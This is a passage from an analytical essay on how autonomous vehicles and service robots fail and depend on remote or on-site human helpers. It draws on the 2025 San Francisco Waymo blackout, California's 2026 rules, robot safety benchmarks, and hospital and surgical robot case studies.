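Accounts of the scale differ. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stoppages, not vehicles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The same number appears in the data Waymo gave the state's utilities commission. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m. At most that many cars could have stalled there in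 those hours, and there were about two stoppages for every car that entered.

In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally got through by contacting the company's leadership directly.

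Some of the people who helped that evening had never agreed to do so. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, testified that responders had to move many of the cars themselves and had become "a default roadside assistance". SFCTA gives a lower figure, saying that first responders handled at least two removals directly. Waymo agreed at the hearing that it relied too much on first responders. Participants also discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to attend to stalled cars.

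Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It waited because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

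A calculation with invented request rates shows how suddenly such a backlog can form. Seventy agents who need 30 seconds per answer can handle 8,400 requests an hour. Suppose 800 cars in the dark part of the city each ask ten times an hour, and the other 2,200 cars in the fleet each ask once. That makes 10,200 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After half an hour, a new request has to wait more than six minutes. If the 800 cars ask only five times an hour, the total is 6,200 requests an hour, and there is hardly any wait. A real backlog can't grow forever, because a car waiting for one answer doesn't ask the next question, but the car is stopped in an intersection while it waits.

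Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small. An update now gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo also promised better coordination with the city, more training for its hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city's supervisors when it would have more capacity to respond.

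Reducing requests makes sense if the checks rarely changed what the cars did. If the checks did prevent bad crossings, the update gives up some of that protection. Waymo has published no figures that show which is true. The update also covers only dark traffic lights, and an earthquake or flood would raise different questions in hundreds of cars at once. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that a power cut could also take down wireless communications, leaving the cars unable to reach a helper.

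Two other measures would help with any question. A robot that may have to wait should do so where it blocks nobody, so a car should pull over before the intersection if it can. The operator can also set a limit in advance, such as starting no new trips when the average wait for an answer exceeds one minute. The same applies to a hospital, where one broken lift could make a dozen medicine robots call for help within a few minutes.

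### When the helper is wrong

A helper who answers promptly can still give the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation.

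An empty Waymo car coming toward a school bus with its stop arms out was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. Nobody was hurt.

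The car had correctly stopped before it asked for help, and it could have stayed there until the bus pulled in its stop arms. One wrong answer from the agent overrode that decision.

Waymo had filed a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after federal regulators began looking into similar incidents in Austin in October. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause and does not explain why the agent answered "No". Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that all the companies in its inquiry claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

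One remedy is for the robot to treat an answer as evidence and not as an order. Suppose the car had estimated a 90% chance that the bus was loading children, and that helpers are right 95% of the time whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

That is far too high to justify driving on when waiting takes only a minute or so. A second "No" from another helper would lower it to about 2%, but only if the two helpers make mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same blurred image, they may well make the same mistake.

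However, a robot that gives too much weight to its own estimate will ignore helpers when they are right, which leaves little point in asking. Because the stakes differ, the robot can act immediately on an answer that makes it more careful, such as "stop" or "stay", but should apply a stricter test if its sensors contradict an answer that would release it from a safe state. The medicine robot could lock a drawer when anyone tells it to, but open one containing a dangerous drug only after a badge and a barcode match.

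### Attention and trust over a long shift

People who watch a system that rarely fails tend to notice less over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They may also start accepting the system's proposals without checking them, which is called automation bias. When a robot asks for help, its helper doesn't have to watch it constantly, but does have to understand a situation already underway within seconds. The Austin case doesn't look like automation bias, since the agent's answer went against what the car was doing.

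Ordinary performance measures can make over-trust worse. Suppose a remote helper confirms whether robots may proceed, and the right answer is "no" in 1 of 100 cases. A helper who always presses "yes" without looking is right 99% of the time. A careful helper who catches 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly stops the robot in 2% of the safe ones is right only 97.9% of the time and is slower. A company that rewards accuracy and speed would prefer the first helper, who catches none of the dangerous cases. It should instead measure how many dangerous cases each helper catches.

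Those cases are rare, so measuring this on live requests alone takes a long time. A company could mix in recorded scenes with known answers, much as airports insert images of weapons into the pictures their baggage screeners see. A helper who answers 100 requests an hour, 2% of which are recorded dangerous scenes, would see 50 such scenes in 25 hours. Seeing danger more often would also give the helper a reason to keep looking. Because the recorded scenes add to the workload, the software should suspend them when a backlog forms.

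The wording of a question can also encourage people to agree. "The left drawer is correct. Continue?" invites a quick yes, whereas "Which drawer holds the insulin for bed 4?" makes the helper look. Open questions take longer to answer, so a fleet that uses them needs more helpers, and it makes sense to reserve them for requests where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### What regulators require

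California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer of a driverless car has had to certify the following since 1 July:

- **Telephone line:** remote staff who know the vehicle's situation answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- **Voice link:** an official standing near the car can reach remote staff through it, also within 30 seconds.
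- **Control:** remote staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- **Closed areas:** within two minutes of an official's message, the company instructs its fleet to leave or avoid an area.

During the blackout, the longest wait on the hotline was about a hundred times the new 30-second limit. But that limit applies only to calls from emergency officials. A car that asks its own company for help can wait longer without breaking the rule, and those waits left cars standing at intersections. The two-minute limit also covers only the time the company takes to instruct the cars to leave, not the time they take to do so.

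California also requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The term covers a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote agent's advice and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to count. The 63 cars that people had to retrieve during the blackout probably would, but many of the other stoppages probably wouldn't.

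The rules set requirements for the helpers too. Remote assistants, who advise a car but don't drive it, need training and a driving licence. The licence may be from another country, which matters because some of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. The Assembly committee's paper points out a gap in the limits on hours for remote drivers, who steer a vehicle from a distance. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but those of other vehicles have no such limit, although their attention declines just the same.

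The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has so far relied on pressure. On 8 July 2026 (the date given by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026), it sent a letter to the developers of driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* quotes the main passages. The agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles obstructing police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones.

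In its letter, NHTSA states that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and calls a vehicle's inability to deal with them a functional insufficiency. This makes the problem one for the vehicle's designers as well as for whoever answers the hotline. NHTSA asked developers to focus on fixing it, announced meetings with them by the end of the month, and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that left significant safety problems unsolved. The published passages set no limit on response times and no minimum number of helpers.

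Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote helpers work, their qualifications and the delay on their connection to the vehicle. It would also introduce reporting requirements. If companies had to report how often each fleet asks for help and how long an answer takes, regulators could calculate for themselves how many helpers a company needs and how large a surge in requests its staff could handle before cars start waiting in the road.

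## Comparing success rates with the quality of failure

Every stop takes up a helper's time, so a robot that stops readily needs more staff and has a lower success rate than one that carries on. It can still be the better choice if its failures do less harm and are easier to notice and for a person to take over. If its failures are just as bad, it is the worse choice because it fails more often.

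The argument needs three premises. Failures have to differ greatly in severity, because otherwise only their number matters. Developers have to be able to make failures milder without giving up too many successes. And people have to be available to handle the extra stops. Waymo's remote agents were not available enough to do this during the San Francisco blackout.

### A worked example

Suppose two robots each attempt 1,000 tasks:

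| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 950 | 880 |
| Clean stop | 40 | 119 |
| Harmful failure | 10 | 1 |

Let c be the cost of a clean stop, including the time a person needs to finish the task, and H the cost of a harmful or silent failure. Robot A's failures then cost 40c + 10H in total and robot B's cost 119c + H. B is the better robot if

H/c > 79/9 ≈ 8.8

B avoids nine harmful failures but makes 79 extra stops, so it is better when a harmful failure is more than about 8.8 times as bad as a clean stop.

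If clean stops cost more, harmful failures have to cost proportionally more for B to remain the better choice:

| Cost of a clean stop | Cost of a harmful failure | Total for A | Total for B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90 | 124 | A |
| 1 | 20 | 240 | 139 | B |
| 5 | 20 | 400 | 615 | A |
| 5 | 100 | 1,200 | 695 | B |
| 5 for A, 12 for B | 100 | 1,200 | 1,528 | A |

In the last row, B's stops have overloaded the helpers, so each stop takes longer to resolve. B loses its advantage once its own stops cost more than about 9.2. A buyer who tests a single robot with an attentive engineer beside it will miss these delays, because they only appear when many robots share a few helpers.

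The rule for asking a question gives the same result. If the robots are otherwise alike, 70 of B's 79 extra stops replaced successes and 9 replaced harmful failures. An extra stop therefore had an 11% chance of preventing harm and was worth making if that chance was higher than c/H.

The example assumes that every success is safe. Several benchmarks published in 2026 tested that assumption on learned policies, and in all of them some successes were unsafe.

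### Harm on the way to success

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checked seven policies against rules about how a task should unfold. For example, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch a clean bowl before sanitising, and it must not let go of an object that is only halfway into a cabinet. Five of the policies attempted each of 50 simulated kitchen tasks 50 times, and all seven did the same with 40 simpler tabletop tasks.

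In the kitchen, between 29% and 42% of attempts broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. A robot that does more has more chances to break a rule, so the researchers also counted violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is an event such as letting go of an object. Successful attempts had between 0.7 and 4.1 violations per 100 opportunities. In plating and serving tasks, the rate was higher among successful attempts (about 10 per 100) than among all attempts (about 6). The robots often seem to have reached the goal in these tasks through unsafe contact.

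The monitors rarely flagged violations in recordings of people doing the same tasks by remote control, which suggests the rules were not too strict. They found violations in 0.7% of checks on the kitchen recordings, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations found in the human recordings.

*SafeStage* found a much larger share of unsafe successes. Four policies attempted 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe way to finish and a more direct, unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle rests on top of the can. If the robot moves the can first, the can gets onto the plate but the bottle falls. The policies succeeded in 34% of attempts but succeeded safely in only 10%, so 71% of their successes were unsafe. When the danger was present before the robot moved, as with the bottle, they succeeded safely in less than 4% of attempts.

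Every task contains a trap, so the 71% does not estimate how often success on an ordinary task is unsafe. Comparing the policies is more useful. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 41% of attempts and DreamZero, a policy that also predicts future camera images, in 31%, but their rates of safe success were about the same. Nearly all of π0.5's ten-point lead therefore came from unsafe successes, which a buyer comparing only success rates would have counted in its favor.

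Partial scores can also hide differences between failures. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) present a tool that scores each requirement of a task separately and measures how far an attempt was from meeting or breaking it. They applied it to a benchmark in which a two-armed robot stacks three bowls and then returns its arms to their starting position. π0.5 failed in 6 of 25 attempts, and the benchmark gave all six the same partial score, 15 out of 100. In one, the bowls were neatly stacked but the arms had not returned. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. Someone could fix the first failure by moving the arms, while the second might leave broken dishes.

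Some successes did not last. In a task with two mugs and two plates, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated those 47 and let the policy continue for one second after the benchmark declared success. The goal stayed fulfilled for the whole second in only 16. In one case, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again.

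### Safe because it does nothing

Violation counts have the opposite weakness, since they reward inaction. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attempt vacuously safe if the robot never touches any object that matters to the task. Its benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks, such as closing a jar before lifting it. Each task comes in five versions, with changes to the wording, the background, or the colour or position of objects. Every policy made 3,000 attempts.

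Off-the-shelf policies almost never completed a task, but they broke no safety rule in 78% to 83% of attempts. Between half and four-fifths of these safe attempts were vacuous. The researchers separate the two effects with a simple product:

violation rate = share of attempts in which the robot engages × violation rate once it engages

They then trained the policies further on demonstrations that were both successful and safe. The table shows what this did to π0.5 in the original versions of the tasks:

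| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Engages with the task | 41% | 84% |
| Breaks a rule, share of engaged attempts | 54% | 21% |
| Breaks a rule, share of all attempts | 22% | 18% |
| Succeeds safely | almost 0% | 30% |

The overall violation rate hardly changed, although the robot had become far safer when it acted. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37% because the trained policy engaged much more often, even though its violation rate once engaged fell. A buyer who compared only overall rates would have preferred the untrained SmolVLA, which did almost nothing.

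But engagement is a crude measure. If a robot sees that two jars look alike and asks for help before touching either, Peng and colleagues' definition groups it with a robot that has frozen, although the first has stopped cleanly and the second may have failed silently. To tell them apart, a benchmark would have to record whether the robot reported a problem and how long a person needed to take over. None of the benchmarks in this section does this. They give good evidence that failures and successes differ in how much harm they do, but little evidence about how visible failures are or whether helpers can handle them.

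A composite score can reward inaction too. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) proposes a test for industrial robots that treats collisions as safety violations and timeouts as poor performance. The distinction is sensible because a robot that runs out of time has usually hurt nobody. The test's score out of 100 gives 30 points for successful grasps, 25 for no collisions, 20 for speed, 15 for difficult cases and 10 for a comparison with a baseline.

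Kim tested seven models in 68 simulated scenarios, and none completed a task. One, a version of Nvidia's GR00T, still scored 49, while a hand-written controller that completed every task scored 76. GR00T had no collisions and its attempts were short, averaging 2.2 seconds, but its gripper closed on nothing every time. The score also doesn't reflect differences in harm, because a model loses the same 25 points for one collision as for many. One model with 8 collisions and another with 66 both scored 1.

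Kim's separate pass mark avoids this problem. A robot passes only if it meets all five limits, including a success rate of at least 92% and no collisions. None of the seven models would pass, since none had any successes. The paper is a preprint from the company AgentAI, and the lack of successes may partly reflect how Kim connected the models to the simulator. The scoring problem would remain even if the test results were wrong.

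### The case for success rates

A success rate is easy to understand and requires no judgement about how bad each failure was. It also lets readers directly compare two robots that do the same test. A robot can't easily raise its success rate by doing nothing, which is an advantage over the safe rates of untrained policies and over Kim's score.

Fewer failures usually mean fewer harms. In Huang and colleagues' tests, failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. On the tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates also had fewer violations per opportunity (correlation −0.99). On the kitchen tasks, the more successful policies tended to have more violations, but that comparison involved only five policies, and the correlation (0.66) could easily be due to chance.

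The same effect appears in the worked example, where one in five of robot A's failures is harmful. If its developers raised its success rate from 95% to 99.5% and the mix of failures stayed the same, 1,000 tasks would produce 995 successes, 4 clean stops and 1 harmful failure. That robot would be better than B however much worse a harmful failure is than a clean stop. The argument for B applies only while no such robot is available, and effort spent making failures milder might have gone into preventing them.

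Severity weights are also open to dispute. Harmful failures and stops often affect different people, so a supplier, a manager and a patient may choose very different values of H/c. The definition of harm can also change the result. Mensah and Kress-Gazit monitored the force on a robot's gripper while two policies turned on a stove and put a pot on it. The policies succeeded in 49 and 50 of 50 attempts. Of those successes, 42 and 47 violated a limit of 140 newtons, but only 15 and 12 violated a rule that allows brief peaks of up to 280 newtons. The lower limit follows an ISO specification for robots that work alongside people, but the gripper was pressing a button, so it is debatable whether either count measures harm.

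Success rates also depend on arbitrary limits. In the task with the two mugs, the benchmark requires each mug to be within 30 millimetres of the centre of its plate. One policy succeeded in all 50 attempts and π0.5 in 45. All five of π0.5's failures missed the limit by no more than 4 millimetres, and both mugs stood on their plates each time. Judged by the written instruction, the two policies did equally well.

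Comparisons between different tests are even less reliable. Kim's version of GR00T succeeded in 98% of attempts on a standard set of tabletop tasks it had been trained on, but in none of the 68 industrial scenarios. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the two simulators, but the objects, cameras and layouts also differed.

A success rate also implies a severity weight, because it counts every failure as equally bad, which amounts to setting H equal to c. Few people would defend that value for a robot that handles medicines. With the break-even calculation, people don't have to agree on an exact weight. If the supplier thinks a harmful failure is 20 times as bad as a clean stop and the patient thinks it is 1,000 times as bad, both should choose B, because both values are above the threshold of 8.8. They need to discuss the weight further only if the plausible values lie on both sides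 of the threshold. Buyers can do this calculation themselves if suppliers publish the number of each outcome instead of a single score.

Some people will object to treating an injury as equal to any number of delays. They can instead set a maximum rate of harmful failures and choose the robot with the highest success rate among those that stay below it. They still have to choose a maximum above zero, because any robot that moves has some chance of causing harm.

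### When caution costs successes

For a given robot with given sensors, being more careful usually means stopping in some situations that would have gone well. Preventing each further harmful failure also tends to require more extra stops. If B's developers could prevent its last harmful failure only by adding 200 stops, the change would be worthwhile only if a harmful failure were more than 200 times as bad as a stop. They should therefore measure how many extra stops each stricter setting causes and how many harms it prevents, rather than make the robot as careful as possible.

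A change can also reduce successes while bringing little or no gain in safety. *SafeStage* added a description of the specific danger to the instruction, such as a warning not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe. The success rate fell from 34% to 22%, the rate of safe success fell from 10% to 6%, and violations during the movement became more common. The policies had probably been trained on few such instructions, so the longer text may have interfered more than it helped.

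Huang and colleagues tried something similar with a version of GR00T, in a test they call exploratory. A short request to put safety before success lowered the success rate from 44% to 26% and the share of attempts with a violation from 72% to 69%. A long list of safety rules lowered them to 7% and 65%. With the short request, the robot lost about seven successes for each attempt that no longer broke a rule. That ratio is close to robot B's, but B's lost successes became clean stops, and nothing suggests that GR00T's did.

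Better skills or information can improve both measures at once. The safety filter in the simulated maze did so once it had a network that retained the position of the block. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, achieved something similar through training. They worked with diffusion policies, which start from a random movement and refine it in several steps. Their method needs no new demonstrations. The policy attempts tasks in simulation, and formulas assign a cost to unsafe behaviour, such as poking an object or approaching it out of line. Training then shifts the policy towards this distribution:

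new probability of a movement ∝ old probability × e^(−λ × cost)

Here λ sets how strongly safety counts. Suppose a policy chooses between two movements with equal probability, one with a safety penalty of 1 and the other with no penalty. If λ is 2, it will choose the safer movement 88% of the time. If both movements complete the task, this makes the robot safer without lowering its success rate. But if only the unsafe movement works, the success rate falls from 50% to 12%.

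Wu and colleagues tested four policies on seven simulated two-arm tasks. For each policy, the success rate and the share of attempts without a safety violation both rose on average. For the simplest policy, the success rate rose from 45% to 73% and the share without a violation from 41% to 65%. Real robots also improved on both measures when they poured water, inserted a nail, moved an egg and assembled a graphics card. The choice of safety rules probably explains part of this. A gripper that is out of line with a nail is unsafe and also unlikely to drive it in, so correcting the angle improves both safety and success. A rule to keep away from people would not improve a robot's chance of completing a delivery in the same way.

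The two aims conflicted when λ was too high or when the researchers applied the full safety pressure from the beginning. The policy then moved into unfamiliar situations and lost much of its ability to do the tasks. Gradually increasing the pressure avoided this, but the simplest policy still broke a safety rule in about a third of its attempts.

Training for success alone may leave the risk of each action unchanged. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of an earlier GR00T model that differed only in their training data. The success rate rose from 18% in the weakest version to 55% in the strongest, but all three had about 5 violations per 100 opportunities. The strongest version gripped and released objects more reliably, but more often failed to put them in the right container. It had fewer violations in total because it made fewer accidental contacts and so had fewer opportunities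 to break a rule.

### How many tests a rare harm requires

The comparison between A and B assumes that someone knows how often each robot fails harmfully. Suppose a hospital tries each robot on 50 tasks, the number of attempts per task in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. A fails harmfully in 1% of tasks, so it has a 61% chance of completing the test without a harmful failure. B fails harmfully in 0.1% of tasks, so its chance is 95%. The hospital therefore has a 58% chance of seeing no harmful failure from either robot. It will probably notice that B stops more often but may not see that B fails harmfully less often, so a small test favours A.

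If n independent tests produce no harmful failure, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 50 tests without harm, the true rate of harmful failure could still be almost 6%. After Kim's 68 scenarios without a collision, the collision rate could still be over 4%, so passing that test does not show that a robot never collides with anything. To show that its harmful failure rate is below 0.1%, a robot needs about 3,000 tests without a harmful failure. B, whose rate is exactly 0.1%, would get through 3,000 tests without one only 5% of the time.

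Showing that the two robots differ takes fewer tests than proving that either is safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95% and 88% at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need to test each robot on about 250 tasks. Detecting a difference between harmful failure rates of 1% and 0.1% would take about 1,100 tasks per robot.

Simulators can easily run thousands of attempts, as Peng and colleagues' simulator did, but they contain only the hazards engineers thought to include. Repeating a scenario also provides less information than testing a new one. If a policy always fails in one situation and never in the others, no number of tests in the others will reveal the failure.

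Testers can find more failures by looking where they are likely. Kim first spread 20,000 simulated attempts by hand-written controllers across different conditions, such as the object's weight and slipperiness. For one of the two robots, Kim then added 10,000 attempts in the conditions where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, which made predictions of failure slightly more accurate. The same idea works with real robots. Suppose a drawer jams in 0.5% of deliveries and the medicine robot handles 20% of jams harmfully. Jams then cause harm in 0.1% of deliveries, and testers would probably see no such harm in 50 ordinary deliveries. If they deliberately jammed the drawer in all 50, they would see about ten harmful failures. To estimate the overall rate of harm, they would then multiply the share of jams handled harmfully by how often drawers jam on the ward, which they can find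 out from maintenance records.

Near misses also help, because they are more common than accidents. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool shows how close each attempt came to breaking a rule, so a robot that repeatedly stayed just below a force limit would stand out. This works only for harms that build up in a quantity a sensor can measure, which excludes wrong-drug deliveries. Testers have to provoke those errors directly, for example by loading two drawers with nearly identical vials.

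## The hospital as a test

In the previous section's example, the robot that stops more often is the better choice if a harmful failure is more than about nine times as bad as a clean stop. In a hospital, both can have serious consequences. A wrong drug can kill a patient, but a nurse who leaves a patient to free a stuck robot also takes a risk. How they compare depends on whether the robot carries linen, holds an instrument inside a patient or, as one might someday, hands instruments to a surgeon.

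### The same robot on two wards

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied a hospital that used TUG, a box-like delivery robot from Aethon that travels through corridors and lifts by itself and announces its arrival. Staff on the post-natal ward loved it, and one called it "my buddy". According to the blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying. One problem was that the robot couldn't detect whether it had come at a good time.

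In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot summarises the study's explanation. Critical situations were less common on the post-natal ward, and staff there had fewer tasks to juggle. A maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients was always there to load the linen. On a busier ward, the robot interrupted people who were already doing something urgent.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. The cost of a stop is

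time to free the robot + chance that a patient urgently needs the nurse meanwhile × cost of the delay

Suppose a nurse needs 10 minutes to free the medicine robot, and a delay in an emergency is as bad as 1,000 lost minutes. If the nurse's patients have an emergency once every 200 hours, the risk of such a delay adds less than a minute, so the stop is equivalent to about 11 lost minutes. If they have one every 10 hours, as they might in intensive care, the risk adds 17 minutes, for a total of 27.

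This can change which robot is better. By the break-even ratio from the previous section, the more cautious robot is better on the quiet ward if a harmful failure is worse than losing about 95 minutes, but in intensive care the threshold is about 234 minutes. The hospital could remove most of this difference by sending a porter to free the robot.

A robot that blocks a corridor when it stops also delays other people. Suppose it blocks a bed, and a patient on the way to surgery has to wait 5 minutes. If two porters and six people in the operating room wait too, the hospital loses 40 minutes of staff time, four times as much as the rescue takes. The robot could have avoided this by stopping beside the wall.

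### Moxi at MultiCare

Moxi is a 5-foot, 300-pound robot on wheels with one arm, storage compartments and LED eyes. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, programmed the arm to handle doors and lifts. MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington state, introduced Moxi in 2023 to carry blood samples, supplies and medication. At the peak, 14 of the robots worked in five hospitals.

Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes what happened next, mostly from interviews with nurses. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, said Moxi often got lost in the corridors. It called for help at lift buttons and went back and forth in front of the lift doors because it couldn't work out which lift to take. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually a handler had to walk with it, so it no longer saved staff the walk.

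Lapkin and her colleagues didn't give Moxi blood samples because they feared the samples would reach the lab too late to be usable. They would then have had to draw the blood again, delaying the care of critically ill patients. The hospital also had a pneumatic tube system that moved things between floors. Another nurse said she and her colleagues used Moxi most often to send sweets to other floors.

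At Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, Moxi followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner. She couldn't get out until the robot reached its floor and left. The robot may not have logged this as a failure, since it completed its ride. If it had stopped there with a fault, she would have been stuck behind a 300-pound robot. A robot that shares lifts therefore needs a rule about where it may stand when someone else is inside, and wheels that a person can release by hand.

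Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. In an email to staff, Tacoma General's management wrote that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". According to the Nurse.org article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, MultiCare's spokesman, Scott Thompson, gave a similar reason, saying that the cost of the robots didn't match how much staff used them. He told Proof News that MultiCare had learned a lot about what worked and what needed adjusting.

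Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, replied that MultiCare had been an important early partner and helped the company refine how its robots use lifts. Diligent had kept engineers at the hospitals for an extended period to make changes quickly. Thomaz also said that pneumatic tubes meet a different need, since they move small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi carries bulkier loads and makes several stops.

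Ruth Gelbach, a nurse at Good Samaritan, said the robot arrived during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for more staff. The dispute may have made them less patient with the robot, but the reason management gave, low use, is consistent with the nurses' accounts.

Neither article mentions Moxi injuring a patient or delivering a drug to the wrong place, so it seems to have failed fairly safely. It also failed visibly, by calling for help at the lift. But the stops made nurses unwilling to trust it with urgent deliveries, and few of the remaining jobs were worth its price. A robot that fails safely and legibly can still be a bad purchase if it fails too often for the people around it.

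### Delivery robots in 2026

Other hospitals still use Moxi. Diligent reports nearly 100 robots in more than 25 hospital systems and over 1.3 million completed tasks. Serve Robotics, which makes food delivery robots, bought the company for $29 million in January 2026. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed they still use it, and the rest didn't respond.

Good results are harder to check than bad ones. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation describes robots that deliver meals at Central DuPage Hospital near Chicago. This gives staff more time with patients, and the hospital's meal satisfaction scores are among the best of their kind. But neither such scores nor the number of completed tasks shows how often someone had to free a robot. If staff had stepped in during 5% of Moxi's 1.3 million tasks, they would have done so 65,000 times.

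The negative evidence is limited too. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering researcher at Binghamton University, looked at Reddit posts about Moxi and found that all 19 users with direct experience of it felt negatively about it, but people who are content with a delivery robot have little reason to write about it online.

Serve expects each hospital to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year. If an hour of a nurse's time costs $60, the robots have to save roughly 9 to 18 hours of nursing time every day to pay for themselves, beyond the time staff spend loading, charging and rescuing them. A hospital with long corridors and no tube system might manage that. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, points out that many hospitals consist of linked buildings with long hallways, lifts and stairs, which are also the places where robots struggle most.

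Koppel also mentions a drawback that exists even when a delivery goes well. A delivery robot does not hear someone gasping or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor, whereas a nurse walking down the corridor might.

### When a surgical robot stops

Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, for example, the surgeon sits at a console and moves instruments that the robot's arms hold inside the patient. The surgeon chooses where to cut, but the robot's software determines whether a fault is serious enough to stop the robot.

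*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) lists the error codes that appear most often in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. In the most common group, with more than 200 reports, the readings from a joint's two position sensors differ by more than a set tolerance. This fault is recoverable. The arms hold their position, and the staff can clear the error and continue. A power supply outside its voltage range is a non-recoverable fault, and the staff must restart the system. If the restart fails, they must finish the operation without the robot.

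Holding position gives the team time but doesn't end the emergency. The surgeon at the console is some distance from the patient and sees only what the camera shows, so an assistant at the bedside has to act first. The assistant checks what each instrument is gripping. Jaws closed on tissue have to be opened before the instrument comes out, which may require a hand tool if the motors have no power. If the jaws are holding a bleeding vessel shut, another clamp has to be in place before they open. The team can then withdraw the instruments, move the arms away and continue the operation with hand-held keyhole instruments or through a larger incision.

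Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, though the robot had not caused all of the deaths and injuries. The table shows the main types of malfunction. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Malfunction | Reports | With injury or death | With conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
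| System error | 536 | 24 (4%) | 330 (62%) |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 (7%) | 145 (53%) |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 120 (8%) | 38 (2%) |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 (17%) | 18 (2%) |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 54 (5%) | 93 (9%) |

System errors and video problems made up 7% of all reports but led to 59% of the conversions. Arcing rarely led to a conversion but accounted for the most injuries. A frozen arm is hard to miss, but a spark from damaged insulation can burn tissue outside the camera's view. A manufacturer that only tried to reduce conversions would therefore neglect the burns.

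Starting again after a stop can be dangerous too. In a heart operation in 2010, an instrument felt stuck when the surgeon moved the controls, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In another case in 2012, an arm jumped and its forceps cut an artery, and the team converted to open surgery. The team should therefore move the instruments away from vessels before resuming, if it can, and the software should keep the first movements slow.

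The best time to find a fault is before the first incision. Staff noticed 1,019 of the reported malfunctions before the procedure started, and they had to reschedule only 20 of these operations and convert 2. Self-tests at start-up can find a weak brake or an unresponsive motor while the operation can still be postponed.

### What the reports cannot show

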